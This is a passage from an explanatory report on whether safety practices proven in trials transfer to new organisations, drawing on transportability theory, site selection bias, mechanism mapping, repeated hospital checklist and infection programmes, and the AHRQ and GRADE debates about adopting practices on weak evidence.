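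| | Managers act on reports | Managers do not act | Average in the trial | Average in the target sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an incident without the scheme | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| With the scheme | 6% | 10% | 6.8% | 9% |
| Reduction | 40% | 0% | 32% | 10% |

The 9 percent in the last column comes from the formula: 0.06 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.09. A regulator who relied on the trial's average would expect more than three times the actual benefit, even though the trial contained no error.

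Averaging the percentage reductions directly (40 × 0.25 = 10) works here only because both kinds of site start with the same risk. Managers who ignore reports probably run more dangerous sites. If their sites had a 20 percent chance of an incident, the scheme would reduce incidents by about 27 percent in the trial and 6 percent in the target sector.

Neither average is a good prediction for a single organization with one set of managers, which will get either a 40 percent reduction or nothing. A huge trial might produce a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 34 percent for the average effect even if no organization had an effect in that range. An organization would learn more by counting how many of its own last 50 incident reports led to a repair.

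### Where the formula fails

The formula gives the right answer only if sites with the same value of z would have the same outcome under the practice in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams to mark where two populations might differ, from which they can derive whether a result transfers and, if so, by what formula. But they acknowledge that drawing the diagram takes considerable background knowledge and that the data alone may not reveal which diagram is right.

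The prediction can be wrong if researchers use a proxy because they cannot measure the condition itself. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, they record people's language skills instead of their age. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skills, and so may respond differently to the treatment. In the reporting example, researchers might record whether a site has a written rule that managers must act on reports. Suppose that managers in the trial follow the rule wherever it exists. In the target sector, a regulator requires the rule at every site, but only a quarter of managers obey it. With the written rule as z, the formula predicts a 40 percent reduction for the whole sector, but the actual reduction is 10 percent.

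Introducing a practice can also change the conditions it depends on. Cartwright gives an example from American schools in *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*. Randomized trials in Tennessee had found that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half statewide within a year, which doubled the demand for teachers and classrooms. The quality of both fell, and scores barely improved. If a government required every company in an industry to adopt an SMS at once, there could similarly be too few experienced safety managers. To account for such effects, Pearl and Bareinboim replace P\*(z) with P\*(z | do(x)), the distribution of the condition once the practice is in place. A company can rarely observe that distribution before it adopts the practice.

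Prediction is harder when the target organization has a condition that was absent from every study site. For example, the target company might pay managers a bonus for low incident counts when none of the trial sites did. Its managers might then discourage reports, in which case the scheme could conceal hazards. The formula requires the probability of an incident given both the scheme and the bonus, but the trial has no data on that combination, so the analyst has to rely on theory or guesswork.

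### Sites that volunteer

Study sites usually differ from other sites because somebody chose them or they chose to take part. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) measured the consequences using trials run by Opower, an American company. Opower worked with electric utilities to send households letters that gave energy-saving tips and compared their energy use with their neighbors'. By February 2013, it had tested these letters in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

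Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. The prediction was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for a program with reported savings of about 2 percent. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers also responded more strongly. Many utilities began with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save, and extended the program to others later. The early sites were therefore not typical, so the prediction could be too high even if no individual trial was biased.

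Medicine has the same problem. Two large trials in the 1990s supported an operation to treat hardening of the carotid artery in the neck, and surgeons' use of it nearly doubled. But the trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. A later study, which Allcott cites, found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

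This casts doubt on how widely the best available estimate for safety management systems applies, since the 20 percent reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues found comes from workplaces that had sought certification. A mandate could have a smaller effect, because managers who adopt a standard only because the law requires it may put less effort into it. It could also have a larger effect, because the workplaces that sought certification were already safer and may have had less room to improve. Allcott also recognizes that selection can work in either direction. OSHA's inspection lottery was less vulnerable to this bias because the agency drew workplaces without asking whether they wanted to take part, but its results apply most directly to workplaces with high injury rates.

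### Mapping the mechanism

Martin Williams (2017), in *External validity and policy adaptation*, offers a five-step procedure called mechanism mapping, which managers can use to find out which conditions a practice depends on before it fails. The manager writes down the chain of events by which the practice is supposed to work and the conditions each link requires. She compares those conditions with the ones in the new organization, changes the practice wherever they don't match, and repeats the process for the revised version.

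In the map for the Bangladesh project, the one clear mismatch is that mothers did not control the household's food. Williams suggests extending the lessons to husbands and mothers-in-law through home visits. These visits add conditions to check, such as whether the project can pay for them, find suitable staff, and win the trust of the people visited.

Here is how an invented ferry company might map confidential incident reporting, one component of an SMS, after a successful trial at larger shipping companies:

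| Link in the chain | What it requires | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|
| Crew members notice hazards | Workers can see the faults that lead to accidents | Past accidents mostly involved doors and steering gear that crews check every day |
| They report them | They believe that a report will not cost them their jobs | Half the crew are on short contracts and fear that nobody will rehire them |
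| Someone assesses the reports | A trained person has the time | The safety officer has a free day each week, which is probably enough |
| Someone repairs the faults | The person who sees the reports can order repairs | Only the fleet director can take a ship out of service, and she would not see the reports |

The planner identifies two possible changes from the map. An outside body could receive the reports and remove the names, and the fleet director could get a weekly summary. On the second pass, the planner notices that the company has only four ships. If the summary identifies the ship, the director can probably guess who wrote the report, but if it doesn't, she won't know which ship to repair. The company might therefore guarantee that short-contract workers will be rehired for a year, which would protect them even if she guessed correctly. The planner should also map how the practice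 could cause harm. For instance, managers might use the reports to blame crews, who would then start hiding faults.

Williams presents this as a way to organize judgment, not as a scientific test of whether a policy will work. A map's usefulness depends on how well the planner lists the conditions. His own example benefits from hindsight, since he already knew which link had broken in Bangladesh. Planners can reduce the risk of missing a condition by doing a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the practice has already failed and ask why. A reviewer on a World Bank blog liked that suggestion in Cartwright and Hardie's book, but regretted that they did not discuss mechanism experiments, which test a single link in the chain. The ferry company could run one by submitting 20 test reports of minor faults and counting how many lead to repairs.

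Each change to a practice moves it further from the version that researchers tested, so their evidence applies less well. Williams (2020), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, describes a trade-off between the strength and relevance of outside evidence and the planner's knowledge of local conditions. A manager who has a strong trial from comparable companies but knows little about her own workforce might do best to copy the practice exactly. She has more reason to adapt it if she knows her workforce well and the trial evidence is weak or comes from companies unlike hers.

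### Would more trials solve the problem?

Many supporters of randomized trials would simply repeat the trial in many different places. They argue that a practice that works in refineries, shipyards and hospitals will probably work in a warehouse too. Cartwright agrees that varied trials strengthen the case, but she compares this reasoning to concluding that all swans are white after seeing many white swans. Such inferences work for some properties and not for others, so one needs a reason to think that a practice's effect is the kind that generalizes.

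The number of sites does matter if researchers choose them at random. If a practice helped at all of 30 randomly chosen sites, then by the rule of three it probably fails to help at no more than about 10 percent of sites in the same population. But a cluster randomized trial normally estimates only the average effect across sites, because each site either has the practice or doesn't. To learn where the practice works, researchers have to record likely support factors and compare effects between groups of sites, which takes much more data. If the California researchers had split their companies into two equal groups and compared the effect of inspection between them, the standard error of the difference would have been about 8 percentage points, twice the standard error of the overall effect.

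Researchers can also combine trials from different kinds of sites to predict an effect they couldn't predict from any single trial. If one trial includes only sites where managers act on reports and another only sites where they don't, researchers can predict the average effect in a sector with both kinds of site only by combining the two. Pearl and Bareinboim refer to more general results of this kind.

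The Opower trials show the limits of repeating a trial at sites that were not randomly selected. Allcott concluded that even 111 trials might not allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the participating utilities still seemed to differ from the rest in ways he could not measure. Few organizational practices will ever have a tenth as many trials. Yet he also found that randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-randomized study at that same site. This supports the evidence hierarchy, since it suggests that a company that compares its own departments without random assignment may be misled more than one that relies on randomized trials from elsewhere.

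Cartwright's alternative requires knowledge that people often lack. Randomized trials are most attractive when nobody knows the other causes of an outcome, but a manager in that position can't check whether the same causes operate at her company. In her paper on Bangladesh, Cartwright asks how science can help people find the right level of abstraction for a principle that two places share, and answers, "I don't know an answer". She would also like planners to build a causal model for each case, but she acknowledges that there are no set procedures for doing so and that people "often are at sea".

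These admissions weaken her approach as a method, but not her criticism of predicting directly from trial results. Managers who don't ask about support factors are still assuming they are present. The greater risk is that managers will use "local knowledge" to justify the kind of expert opinion that evidence-based medicine set out to replace, since those who like a practice can easily persuade themselves that their company has what it needs. They can reduce this risk by writing down a prediction for each link before the practice begins, such as how many reports they expect in six months and what share will lead to repairs. If the reports arrive but the repairs don't, they will know which premise was false long before they could learn it from accident figures.

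## Hospital safety programs repeated in new places

Companies seldom repeat a safety program while researchers study it, but hospitals have done so several times. Infections and deaths are also common enough among hospital patients for researchers to measure the results. Three of these programs had good results at first: a surgical checklist, a campaign against bloodstream infections, and a childbirth checklist. Each later had disappointing results in at least one place, and the researchers recorded enough detail to look for the reasons.

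### The surgical checklist in three settings

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any antibiotics were given within the previous hour, introduce themselves by name and role, discuss what could go wrong, and count the sponges and needles.

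*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals there introduced one. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reported a stepped-wedge trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order.

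| Study | Operations before and after | Complications | Odds ratio | Deaths | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.82) |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) | 0.71% → 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% → 12.4% | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.66) | 1.6% → 1.0% | 0.65 (0.37 to 1.15) |

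An odds ratio below 1 favors the checklist, and the brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals. The Ontario ratios are the published ones, adjusted for differences between patients. The other ratios were calculated from the published rates, treating every patient as independent, so their intervals are probably too narrow. The Norwegian figures for deaths cover only operations in which staff used the whole checklist.

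The Ontario study had enough data to rule out anything close to the effect on complications seen in the first eight hospitals. For deaths, its confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth. The estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would mean about 260 fewer deaths a year across the study's roughly 437,000 annual operations, so the study does not prove that the checklist is useless.

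The Norwegian trial ranks highest of the three studies on the NHMRC ladder, at level II. The other two have no concurrent control group, so they rank at level III-3 if patients are the unit of study and at level IV if hospitals are. But the Norwegian trial randomized only the order in which five specialties started using the checklist, and its analysis did not account for similarities among operations within a specialty. Orthopedics started first, so it made up a third of the operations before the checklist and more than half afterwards, though adjusting for specialty and for how sick the patients were hardly changed the estimate. Deaths fell significantly only at the smaller hospital, where the rates imply about a dozen deaths before the checklist and one after.

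### What changed in the operating room

Complications did not fall most at the hospitals that improved most on the list's items, although they should have if those items are what prevents complications. Haynes and colleagues recorded six of the steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent overall. Complications fell by 19, 35 and 41 percent at the three hospitals where that share rose by 45 percentage points or more, and by 27, 40 and 74 percent at three where it barely changed.

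The 74 percent is fairly easy to explain. Staff at that hospital almost never evaluated the patient's airway, so they never completed all six steps, but they raised the share of patients who got antibiotics on time from 30 to 96 percent. Surgical site infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The 40 percent is harder to explain, because that hospital already completed all six steps for 94 percent of its patients.

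The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure their effect. Another possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied. The results did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, but staff who had just attended lectures about the checklist almost certainly knew about the project.

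The Norwegian trial raises the same question. After the checklist was introduced, staff skipped some or all of it in 820 of the 3,083 operations. About 15 percent of these 820 operations led to complications (calculated from the published rates), compared with 20 percent of operations before the checklist and 11.5 percent when staff used all of it. The complication rate therefore fell by about a quarter even where staff did not complete the checklist. Better teamwork may have carried over to those operations, or they may have differed in some other way. In a separate survey, the researchers did not find the expected improvement in safety culture.

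### Did Ontario's surgeons use it?

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist covered his remarks under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff completed it in only 39 percent of operations.

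Compared with the period before the Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77 percent lower when staff completed it and 57 percent higher when they did not use it at all. These figures are weaker evidence for completing the checklist than they seem, because a team is more likely to skip it when rushing a dying patient into surgery. This kind of confounding makes it unsafe to judge a program by the results of those who follow it most closely.

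Some arithmetic shows how much poor use could explain:

expected reduction = share of operations with real use × reduction where teams really use it

If proper use of the checklist reduces complications by 36 percent, as in the first eight hospitals, and Ontario's teams used it properly in 39 percent of operations, complications there would have fallen by about 14 percent. But the confidence interval for Ontario excludes reductions larger than roughly 10 percent, so proper use would have to have occurred in fewer than about 28 percent of operations. For deaths, the same calculation gives an 18 percent reduction, which is just inside the interval. Poor use could therefore explain the whole shortfall only if most teams were merely ticking boxes. Otherwise, the original effect was exaggerated, or Ontario's administrative records missed some of the kinds of complications that the checklist prevents.

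Urbach and colleagues also suggest that the hospitals needed more team training, which the province did not require. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special program or education to introduce the checklist. Training also does not guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which surgical teams received both training and coaching. Across 6,935 operations, the death rate went from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, although infections after colorectal surgery halved.

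Results were better in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study that associated the checklist with a 36.6 percent relative reduction in deaths after surgery there. The death rate fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals introduced the checklist, compared with 0.003 points a year before. There was no such change among patients who did not have surgery. But Scotland adopted the checklist as part of a larger national safety program, so other parts of the program may explain some of the reduction.

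### Infections in Michigan and England

Many patients in intensive care have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through the line. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported on a program at 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The program promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and wearing full protective clothing, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines as soon as possible.

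Besides using a checklist of these practices, the units stocked a cart with the necessary supplies, had staff stop colleagues who broke the rules (except in emergencies), and received regular reports on their patients' infections. They also adopted a program to improve safety culture, a daily sheet of goals for each patient, and measures against pneumonia.

The rate of central-line infections fell by 38 percent in the first three months after the program was in place (rate ratio 0.62, 95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.81) and was down by 66 percent after 16 to 18 months (0.34, 0.23 to 0.50). The median unit reached zero infections, but this would be expected even at the final average rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use. A typical unit had about 450 such days per quarter, so it would average 0.63 infections a quarter. About 53 percent of such units (e^−0.63) would therefore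 report none in any given quarter, even though infections were still occurring.

The study had no control group, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the program, and nobody checked whether staff followed the five practices. However, infection-control specialists outside the units' own teams counted the infections, and the fall was even larger in the 53 units with complete data.

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat this success with a national program called Matching Michigan. Nearly all the country's intensive care units took part, and 215 of them submitted data covering about 439,000 days of central-line use. The units joined in four successive groups, but not in random order. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 line-days, a 60 percent reduction (p < 0.0001).

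Each new group entered with an infection rate close to the one earlier groups had reached with the program, and rates did not fall faster after the units received their training. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care, which the program did not target, fell at the same pace. A simple before-and-after study would have made the program look very successful.

The program may still have contributed something. Units waiting to join could read about the methods on a public website, and some may have tried to improve before joining, so they were not a clean control group. The infection counts are also uncertain. Among 17 units whose records the evaluators checked, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days, and a unit that rarely tests for infections will miss many of them.

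The English result casts some doubt on the size of the effect in Michigan, because American infection rates had also been falling for years. The program probably still reduced infections there, but by less than 66 percent. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later cluster randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the program did better than the general trend.

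### Nineteen intensive care units up close

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English intensive care units, 17 of which were in the program, and interviewed 98 staff. At one unit, staff believed the program had transformed their work. At five it had boosted efforts already under way, and at 11 it had changed little.

England's Department of Health had already made the five practices policy in 2007, and the two units outside the program followed them as well. One senior doctor said that wearing a hat was basically the only difference. The English units also started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, so they had less to gain.

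The English organizers copied most of the Michigan program's technical content but not the way people worked together. In Michigan, a prestigious university and the state's hospital association led the program. Teams from all over the state began with weekly conference calls and met every six months. In England, a government agency was in charge, and each group attended two training events and did not meet again. Staff who had worked for years under harsh infection targets often saw the program as one more demand for data. Only three of the 17 units handed out the survey meant to start a discussion about safety. Eight understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, and only two did so consistently.

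Two hospitals could have the same checklist and still insert lines very differently. Staff in the transformed unit discovered that its infection rate was much higher than anyone had thought. A young senior doctor then arranged for an experienced nurse to watch each insertion and interrupt if something was wrong, even when a senior doctor was inserting the line. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves for protection, because the doctor in charge did it that way and would allow nothing else.

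This account is persuasive, but it relies partly on staff's beliefs about what had changed their behavior, which may be mistaken. One of the study's authors had been the program's senior clinical lead. The comparison with Michigan is weaker still. Nobody made similar observations there at the time, and the theory of how that program worked was developed afterwards, partly by the people who had run it. The observers acknowledge that the Michigan program may not have worked that way.

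### Better practice without fewer deaths

The WHO also produced a checklist for childbirth. *Improving Quality of Care for Maternal and Newborn Health* (Spector, Agrawal and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of it at a hospital in southern India. Birth attendants carried out an average of 10 of 29 essential practices at each birth before the checklist was introduced, and 25 afterwards. The study was not designed to detect a change in deaths.

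*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the BetterBirth trial, which paired 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. Observers at a sample of births found that, after two months of coaching, attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73 percent of the recommended practices, compared with 42 percent in the others. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 62 and 44 percent.

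The trial followed about 157,000 births. Within a week, the baby or mother had died or the mother had had a severe complication in 15.1 percent of births in the coached facilities and 15.3 percent in the others (relative risk 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). Deaths alone did not differ significantly either.

The coaches clearly changed what people did, at least while observers were present. But a checklist can only remind an attendant to prepare for a baby that does not breathe or to refer a woman who is bleeding. It cannot give her the skill to revive the baby, or supply an ambulance or a surgeon. The improvement in practice may also have been too small to have a large effect on harm. If perfect adherence prevented 30 percent of the harm that occurs with no adherence, and the benefit grew steadily in between, a rise of 25 percentage points would prevent about 8 percent.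 A reduction of that size would be worthwhile across a whole state, and it lies well inside the trial's confidence interval.

Adherence to a procedure is therefore another surrogate outcome that can improve a great deal without any detectable improvement in survival.

### What exactly is the treatment?

A drug trial tests a known dose of a known substance, but "checklist" in the title of a hospital study can mean at least three things: a document, its use by the intended staff, or a change in how those staff work together. A ministry can require the document, and managers can observe whether staff use it if they make the effort. A change in how staff work together, such as a nurse feeling able to interrupt a surgeon, is much harder to require or observe.

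Besides the checklist, the first eight surgical hospitals each had a local leader, support from management, a full-time data collector, a visit from the researchers and a report on their own weaknesses. Three began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. Ontario's hospitals were under a public reporting requirement and introduced the checklist in their own ways. A reviewer who pools the two studies under "surgical checklists" is therefore averaging the effects of different interventions.

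The evidence does not settle which of the three matters most. BetterBirth shows that using a checklist may not be enough. The hospital where antibiotic use tripled shows that one item can sometimes account for most of the improvement, without culture being needed to explain it. The transformed unit in England suggests that working relations can determine whether staff follow the items at all. The technical steps still matter when working relations are good, since a friendly team that doesn't clean the patient's skin will still cause infections.

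### Fixing the form or the function

Evaluators use "fidelity" to mean how closely people follow a program's intended design. Before they can measure it, someone has to decide which parts of the program must stay the same from place to place.

Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex Interventions*, proposed standardizing a program's function instead of its form. For example, instead of giving every site the same information kit about depression, a program could require each site to inform its patients in a way that suits local languages, literacy and habits. The kits may look quite different, but Hawe and her co-authors would still count this as one standardized intervention and would be willing to test it in a randomized trial.

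On this view, a hospital can adapt a program to local conditions without losing fidelity to it. Norwegian hospitals expanded the surgical checklist to 20 items and fitted it to their own routines. In Ontario, 79 of the 92 hospitals that supplied their checklists used a Canadian version, nine had written their own and four used the WHO's. Urbach and colleagues found that which version a hospital used made little difference. Matching Michigan kept much of the original program's form, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that it lost functions such as creating a community of units that pushed one another to improve.

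If a program fails somewhere, its supporters can always excuse the failure by saying that the site missed the program's essential function, particularly if they identified that function only after the first success. Designers can avoid this by defining the function beforehand in a way that others can check. If the function is that anybody may stop an unsafe procedure, an observer can count how often staff break a rule and how often a colleague stops them. A site where nobody intervenes has not carried out the program, regardless of its paperwork.

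A safety program should prescribe some parts exactly and let hospitals adapt others. Chlorhexidine kills bacteria the same way in Detroit and London, so a hospital has no good reason to replace it with something it prefers. But how a nurse should challenge a senior doctor depends on the hospital, so the program should let each unit arrange this its own way, as long as nurses actually do it.

Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) has issued guidance on such programs since 2000. It calls them complex interventions because they have several interacting parts, require different groups of people to change their behavior, or leave room for local variation. The first version resembled the phases of drug development, from theory and early modeling to a large trial. *A New Framework for Developing and Evaluating Complex Interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current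 version, which covers developing or choosing an intervention, testing its feasibility, evaluating it and putting it into practice. Researchers may move back and forth among these phases.

Under the MRC guidance, researchers should write down a program theory, which describes how they expect the intervention to work and under what conditions. They should then study how people carry it out, how it interacts with its surroundings, and whether it has an effect on average. This work does not replace randomized trials. BetterBirth, a large randomized trial, was informative partly because the researchers measured both what attendants did and what happened to mothers and babies. If they had measured only deaths, nobody would know whether the coaching failed to change what attendants did or changed it without saving lives.

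### Why a repetition fails

A program can disappoint in a new place because the first result was wrong, because staff did not really carry it out, or because the support factors it needed were missing. The right response depends on the cause. More training won't help if the original effect came from a general trend, and it is a mistake to abandon a program that staff never used.

Researchers need a controlled study in places like the original ones to find out whether the first result was wrong. Matching Michigan compared groups that started the program at different times, which revealed a trend that the Michigan study could not have separated from the program's effect. Someone not responsible for the program has to watch staff work to find out whether they carried it out, since Ontario's reports of near-perfect use are weak evidence that they did. If staff did carry it out and the harm remained,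 missing support factors become a more plausible explanation. Even then, researchers should name the missing factor and predict which sites will do better because they have it.

The three problems can also occur together. Suppose that a first study reports a 36 percent reduction in harm, but a third of that came from a general trend and the excitement of being in a study. The true effect is then 24 percent. If staff at the new sites really use the program half the time, 12 percent remains. If the necessary conditions exist at only half of those sites, the average reduction is 6 percent:

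36 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 6

None of these problems is extreme, but together they remove five-sixths of the promised benefit. A 6 percent reduction would fit within Ontario's intervals for both complications and deaths. Nobody can tell how much each problem contributed in Ontario, because no independent observers recorded how surgical teams there used the checklist.

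## Deciding whether to adopt a practice on weak evidence

Managers and regulators often have to choose safety practices before researchers have tested them as thoroughly as they later tested the surgical checklist. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and hospitals wanted to know what to do. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned a team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco to review the evidence. The team's report, *Making Health Care Safer* (2001), led to a dispute over how much evidence a safety practice needs.

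### Grading 79 practices in six months

AHRQ's *An Introduction to the Report* describes how 40 authors reviewed more than 3,000 publications on 79 practices in under six months. *Evidence-based Review Methodology*, from the UCSF-Stanford Evidence-based Practice Center, sets out the two scales they used to grade each study. One ranked the study's design, from randomized trials down to observational studies without controls. The other ranked its outcome, with illness, injury and death first, then surrogate outcomes with a well-established link to them, then measures without an established link, and finally outcomes irrelevant to safety. The NHMRC ladder has no scale for outcomes.

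The editors then sorted 73 practices into five groups. These examples come from the chapter *Practices Rated by Strength of Evidence*:

| Evidence and impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Greatest | Preventing blood clots; beta-blockers around the time of surgery; full sterile barriers when inserting a central line |
| High | Hip protectors; changes in nurse staffing |
| Medium | Computerized drug ordering; bed alarms |
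| Lower | Efforts to improve handwashing; packaging drugs in single doses; aviation-style teamwork training |
| Lowest | Counting sponges after surgery; checklists for anesthesia equipment; protocols against operating on the wrong body part |
| Not rated | Promoting a culture of safety; designing medical devices around human limitations; naps for night staff |

The editors left five practices unrated because they had a long history outside medicine but too few evaluations within it. A low rating is also hard to interpret because the groups combined the strength of the evidence with the potential impact. Most American hospitals already packaged drugs in single doses, so promoting the practice further could achieve little. The reviewers accepted that clean hands prevent infection and rated education, better-placed sinks and other ways of getting staff to wash their hands more often.

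### The exchange in JAMA

In July 2002 the medical journal *JAMA* published a critique of the report, *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, along with a reply. In the critique, Leape, Berwick and Bates called the report "superb and groundbreaking", but they worried that hospitals would abandon good practices because they lacked trials. Their examples included handwashing, single-dose packaging, marking the site of an operation, and reading back spoken orders. Leape has also noted that researchers tended to run trials of practices that happened to interest them, so the existence of a trial is a poor guide to how many errors a practice prevents.

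People who favor adopting safety practices on weak evidence argue that if hospitals wait for proof, patients will die from errors that a sensible practice could have prevented. Their best example is aviation, which became very safe through hundreds of small changes to equipment, procedures and training, without a randomized trial of each one.

*Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare* looks for lessons in aviation but can't identify which practices made flying safer. It describes the same difficulty with anesthesia, which had become so safe that even large studies at many hospitals could no longer use deaths and serious complications to measure the quality of care. There was little evidence that even standard monitoring had caused the improvement. The airlines' safety record is evidence for all their practices combined, so a hospital that adopts one of them can't assume that it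 contributed to that record. Hospitals had already adopted "total quality management" because of its presumed success in other industries, and evaluations found little evidence that it helped.

*Safe but sound* (Shojania, Duncan and colleagues, 2002) defended the report and distinguished common-sense practices from those with large opportunity costs, where a hospital that adopts one may have to give up another. The report gives several examples of plausible ideas that went wrong. Doctors had expected hormone replacement therapy to prevent deaths from heart disease and drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to save lives, but good studies contradicted both expectations. Many hospitals discouraged doctors from giving spoken orders because they thought these caused errors, but the one thorough study that the reviewers found recorded fewer errors in spoken orders than in written ones. Even marking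 the site of an operation, which Leape and colleagues defended, could cause confusion, because some surgeons marked the place to cut and others marked the place to avoid.

Cost mattered most for computerized drug ordering. In *AHRQ Responds*, a letter that December, Shojania, Wachter and McDonald (2002) noted that the main trial had found only a nonsignificant reduction in harm from drugs, although hospitals nationwide were under pressure to spend millions on the technology. They made a similar point about limits on doctors' working hours, which had little hard evidence for them and might do harm by increasing handovers of patients between doctors.

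Both sides accepted that some practices don't need a trial. The reviewers left out the removal of concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards because they thought its value was obvious. An injection of the undiluted drug can stop a patient's heart, and a nurse can't pick up a vial of it by mistake if none is kept on the ward. The two sides disagreed about practices that are more expensive or work less directly, such as building a safety culture.

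Hospitals that started with the practices ranked highest for evidence could also have harmed patients. In their letter, Shojania and colleagues defended ranking beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in the top group. They called the evidence "strong, but not ironclad" and acknowledged that the high rank owed as much to the poor evidence for other practices as to the evidence for beta-blockers. In 2008 POISE, a trial with more than 8,000 surgical patients, found that the beta-blocker metoprolol prevented heart attacks but raised the death rate from 2.3 to 3.1 percent.

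The National Quality Forum, a public-private body that was using the review to choose practices for hospitals, also chose practices from below the top of the list. According to an AHRQ press release (2003), it endorsed 30 practices in 2003, including a culture of safety. On that point it agreed with Leape.

Researchers on the other side kept asking for better tests. In UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007), the physician Andrew Auerbach argues that safety interventions should go through the same rigorous testing as medical technologies. This is difficult because research on treatments gets vastly more money than research on safety. Schiff and Shojania acknowledge this in *Looking back on the history of patient safety* (2021), but also conclude that few if any safety interventions have both robust evidence and widespread adoption. Shojania was not a neutral judge,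 but Leape concedes in his own history of the field that the surgical checklist fell short when it spread to less committed hospitals.

### How the later editions changed

For AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer II* (2013), the reviewers and a panel of experts cut a list of 158 practices to 41. They rated the evidence that each practice works, but they also looked for a theory of why it should work, a description detailed enough for others to copy, and information about where it had succeeded or failed. They accepted that trials are often impossible for large organizational changes and very rare events, and added that the standardization a trial requires may prevent the adaptation some practices need.

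Twenty of the 41 practices had at least moderate evidence of effectiveness. The expert panel "strongly encouraged" hospitals to adopt 10 practices and "encouraged" them to adopt another 12. That makes 22, so the panel must have endorsed at least two practices with weaker evidence.

AHRQ organized the third edition, published in 2020, around types of harm. Since 2023, it has published the fourth as a series of single-topic rapid reviews, after an expert panel helped set the priorities. Reviewers can now update a topic without waiting for the next large volume, but they no longer produce a ranking like the 2001 table, which compared practices as different as mattresses and teamwork training.

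### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence, which it rates at four levels, from the strength of a recommendation. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for nearly everyone. Otherwise it makes a conditional recommendation, also called weak. The panel considers the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and the cost. Even high-certainty evidence can therefore lead to a conditional recommendation. If a drug is certain to add a month of life and cause severe nausea, reasonable patients will disagree about whether to take it.

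Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation, but GRADE allows a strong one in five situations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) gives examples.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests a benefit | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on evidence from seasonal influenza |
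| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach surgery for a lymphoma linked to bacteria |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring disease of the lungs |
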